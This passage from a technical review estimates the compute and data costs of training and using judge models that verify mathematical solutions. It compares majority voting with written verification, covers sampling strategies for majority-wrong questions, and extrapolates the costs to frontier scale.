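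| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | 17,503 problems | Mathematicians' scores, number not stated; automated in the last two rounds | Several rounds, number not stated | Not stated |

A judge can also learn from far fewer problems. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes one trained on 224 problems with about 64 solutions each, or about 14,000 solutions in all. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a much larger run, with 1,000 training steps on about 17,000 problems. If its batch size of 128 refers to problems, with eight outputs for each, the model generated about a million outputs. The number of problems alone is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed.

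DeepSeekMath-V2 also needs a lot of computation on the hardest problems, most of it for judging proofs. The search starts with 64 proofs and 4,096 analyses of them. In each round of revision, the system pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and writes a new proof for every pair, for a total of 512 new proofs. If each new proof gets 64 analyses, a round needs 32,768 analyses, and 16 rounds need more than half a million for a single problem.

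Training a judge can reduce the computation it needs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a judge that looks for errors in pieces of a solution and takes 16 votes on whether each reported error is real. After training, it needed little more than a quarter as much computation to reject 58% of wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. If training reduced the computation of the judge that writes eight checks per candidate by three quarters, and that training used 1.28 million written checks, the savings would offset the training after about 13,000 questions.

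### Which data to pay for

Mathematics has many problems with known answers. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) contains about 103,000 hard problems with final answers that a program can check, so labelling a solution takes almost no compute. But many of a generator's answers to such problems are of little use for training.

Montgomery and colleagues sampled 32,000 problems and collected one answer per problem from each of ten models. They discarded every problem on which all ten were right or all ten wrong, because a judge that learns from comparisons needs both right and wrong answers. They trained on 11,420 problems, 36% of the original number. Strict checking reduces the supply further. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) excludes proofs, ambiguous questions, questions with several parts, and any whose answer isn't a single numeric expression. It also drops pairs of solutions that are too long for the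 judge. That left 628 mathematics questions, which yielded 3,634 pairs.

Wrong answers are worth collecting if they are hard to reject, but a demonstration set may contain none. In VARL's full method, for example, the discriminator trains only on generated corrections that pass the unit tests, so it never has to separate a working correction from a broken one. A developer who wants a discriminator that judges correctness should also collect corrections that fail the tests for subtle reasons.

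Using several generators makes it harder for the judge to rely on one model's habits. Seven of Montgomery and colleagues' ten models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, so their answers may be less varied than those of ten unrelated models. Finding out which answer each model gives most often requires more than one sample per model. With 16 samples from each of ten generators, a developer needs 160 answers per question instead of ten.

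### Finding 1,000 majority-wrong questions

Majority-wrong questions are the scarcest of these data. The table shows what it takes to find 1,000 of them with the 70-billion-parameter generator and 64 candidates per question, if they make up 5% or 20% of the raw questions. The last row assumes that no answer key exists and an expert needs 20 minutes to establish each answer.

| | Rate of 5% | Rate of 20% |
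|---|---|---|
| Raw questions needed on average | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Raw questions needed to be 95% sure | about 21,000 | about 5,250 |
| Candidates, on average | 1.28 million | 320,000 |
| Operations to write them | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Expert time | 6,700 hours | 1,700 hours |

These rates count only questions where the vote is wrong and a correct candidate is present. A developer may know only how often the vote is wrong. If the same rates covered all wrong votes, and 43% of those questions had a correct candidate, as Ma and Zhang found on competition problems, the averages would rise to about 47,000 and 12,000 raw questions.

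Sampling in two stages avoids much of this work. Suppose the generator first writes eight answers to each of the 20,000 questions, and all eight agree on 60% of them. If the developer drops those questions and draws the other 56 answers only for the rest, the total falls from 1.28 million candidates to about 610,000. Experts also have to answer only 8,000 questions, which takes about 2,700 hours. However, the dropped questions include some where the generator gives the same wrong answer almost every time. The judge needs to be trained on those too, so the developer should fully sample a random selection of the dropped questions.

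The training set also needs questions on which the majority is right. Otherwise the judge can learn to reject whatever looks popular.

### More candidates or more judging

Singhi and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed budget when the judge writes out its reasoning. They measure cost as

S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Eight solutions with four checks each, at twice the length of a solution, cost 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units. The same budget pays for a majority vote over 72 solutions. The formula leaves out the cost of reading the solutions, which slightly favours the judge.

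At low compute budgets, the vote was more accurate than the judge in every comparison. The table shows how much compute the judge needed, as a multiple of the vote's, to match the vote's best accuracy and to achieve the reported gain. In each row, the judge was either the model that solved the problems or a version of it trained to check answers. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

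| Model | Benchmark | To match the vote | For the reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to judge | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
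| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The judge eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. But the gains are uncertain because the test sets are small. A 2.5% gain is at most two of the 64 GPQA questions Singhi and colleagues used, and less than one of the 30 AIME problems. The near doubling on AIME 2024 is more impressive, and it fits their finding that the judge helps most on hard problems. A trained judge also matched a prompted one with as little as a sixteenth of the compute.

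For budgets large enough to justify a judge, fitted curves showed the best number of solutions growing in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39, where C is total compute. With ten times the budget, a system should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

A judge that only reads largely avoids this trade-off, because its cost is so small. By itself, Montgomery and colleagues' judge did worse than the vote on AIME 2025, selecting a correct answer 60.8% of the time from 32 candidates when the vote scored 66.6%. They got 69.1% by combining the two. Their rule gives each answer the average score of the candidates that support it, minus

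α × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of candidates, n is the number that give this answer, and α is 0.5. With 32 candidates, an answer given once loses 0.87 and an answer given 15 times loses 0.11, so a rare answer needs a much higher score to win.

On GPQA, the combination scored 65.6% and the vote 63.5%. The published margins of error, about half a point or less, cover only the choice of candidates from a stored pool, not the choice of problems. The lead of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. Still, even a small gain may be worth 2% more compute to a developer.

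Montgomery and colleagues also compared the combination with Heimdall, timing both on one H100. The combination scored higher for budgets below 22.5 minutes per problem. Its lead was 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes but only 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, so the larger figure depends heavily on the time budget. Above 22.5 minutes, more candidates added little, and it was better to spend the time on Heimdall's written checks.

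A system can also use both kinds of judge. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge could read all 64 candidates and pass the best eight to the 70-billion-parameter judge, which checks each eight times. With stored readings, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations in total, less than a quarter of what the larger judge would need to check all 64 eight times each. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how often the smaller judge ranks every correct candidate below eighth. *NOVA* (2026) covers the general case. If a system checks every candidate, a compute budget B is enough for B/(g + v) of them, where g is the compute needed to generate one and v the compute needed to check it. If it checks only some, no universal formula gives the best split of the budget, because the answer depends on how the chance of being correct changes with a candidate's rank.

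The amount of compute can also vary between questions. *BudgetVerify* (2026), which covers financial questions, describes running several levels of checking on training questions and recording how much compute each level used and whether it gave the right answer. A small model then learns to choose a level for each new question. This uses less compute on easy questions, but a shared mistake may make a hard question look easy.

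Before committing compute to this approach, a developer should check whether the candidate answers help the judge. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends having the judge answer each question without seeing the candidates. This adds one pass per question, however many candidates there are. If the judge does as well without them, the developer could save compute by not generating them.

### From measured costs to frontier scale

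Few of these figures are measured times. Liu and colleagues report hours of training, and Montgomery and colleagues report minutes of use. The other comparisons use operation counts calculated from model size and output length. Liu and colleagues' largest models have 8 billion parameters. OpenAI and DeepSeek, the two companies that trained larger systems, don't report training hours.

Extrapolation can still give an order of magnitude. Joint training took 19 hours on eight processors, or 152 processor-hours. If both models were 100 times larger and everything else stayed the same, it would take about 15,000 processor-hours, or about 60,000 if solutions were also four times as long. These estimates assume that 400 steps would still be enough and that the processors would work as efficiently on models too large to fit on one processor. Either assumption could be wrong by a wide margin.

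The size of the judge is also a guess. OpenAI's best results against attackers came from a judge with a hundredth of the generator's pretraining compute. If developers increase training text in proportion to a model's size, pretraining compute grows with the square of the size, so such a judge would have about a tenth of the generator's parameters. Reading the candidates would add about 10% to the compute used to generate them. Nobody has published a test of whether the same ratio suits much larger models or harder subjects.

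Data may become a tighter limit than compute. As a generator improves, it makes fewer mistakes on questions with known answers, and Shao and colleagues note that models went from poor to near-perfect results on competitions such as AIME within a year. If majority-wrong questions fell to 1% of the total, a developer would need 100,000 raw questions, nearly all of DeepMath-103K, to find 1,000 of them. Harder questions would raise the rate again, but experts take longer to establish the answers.
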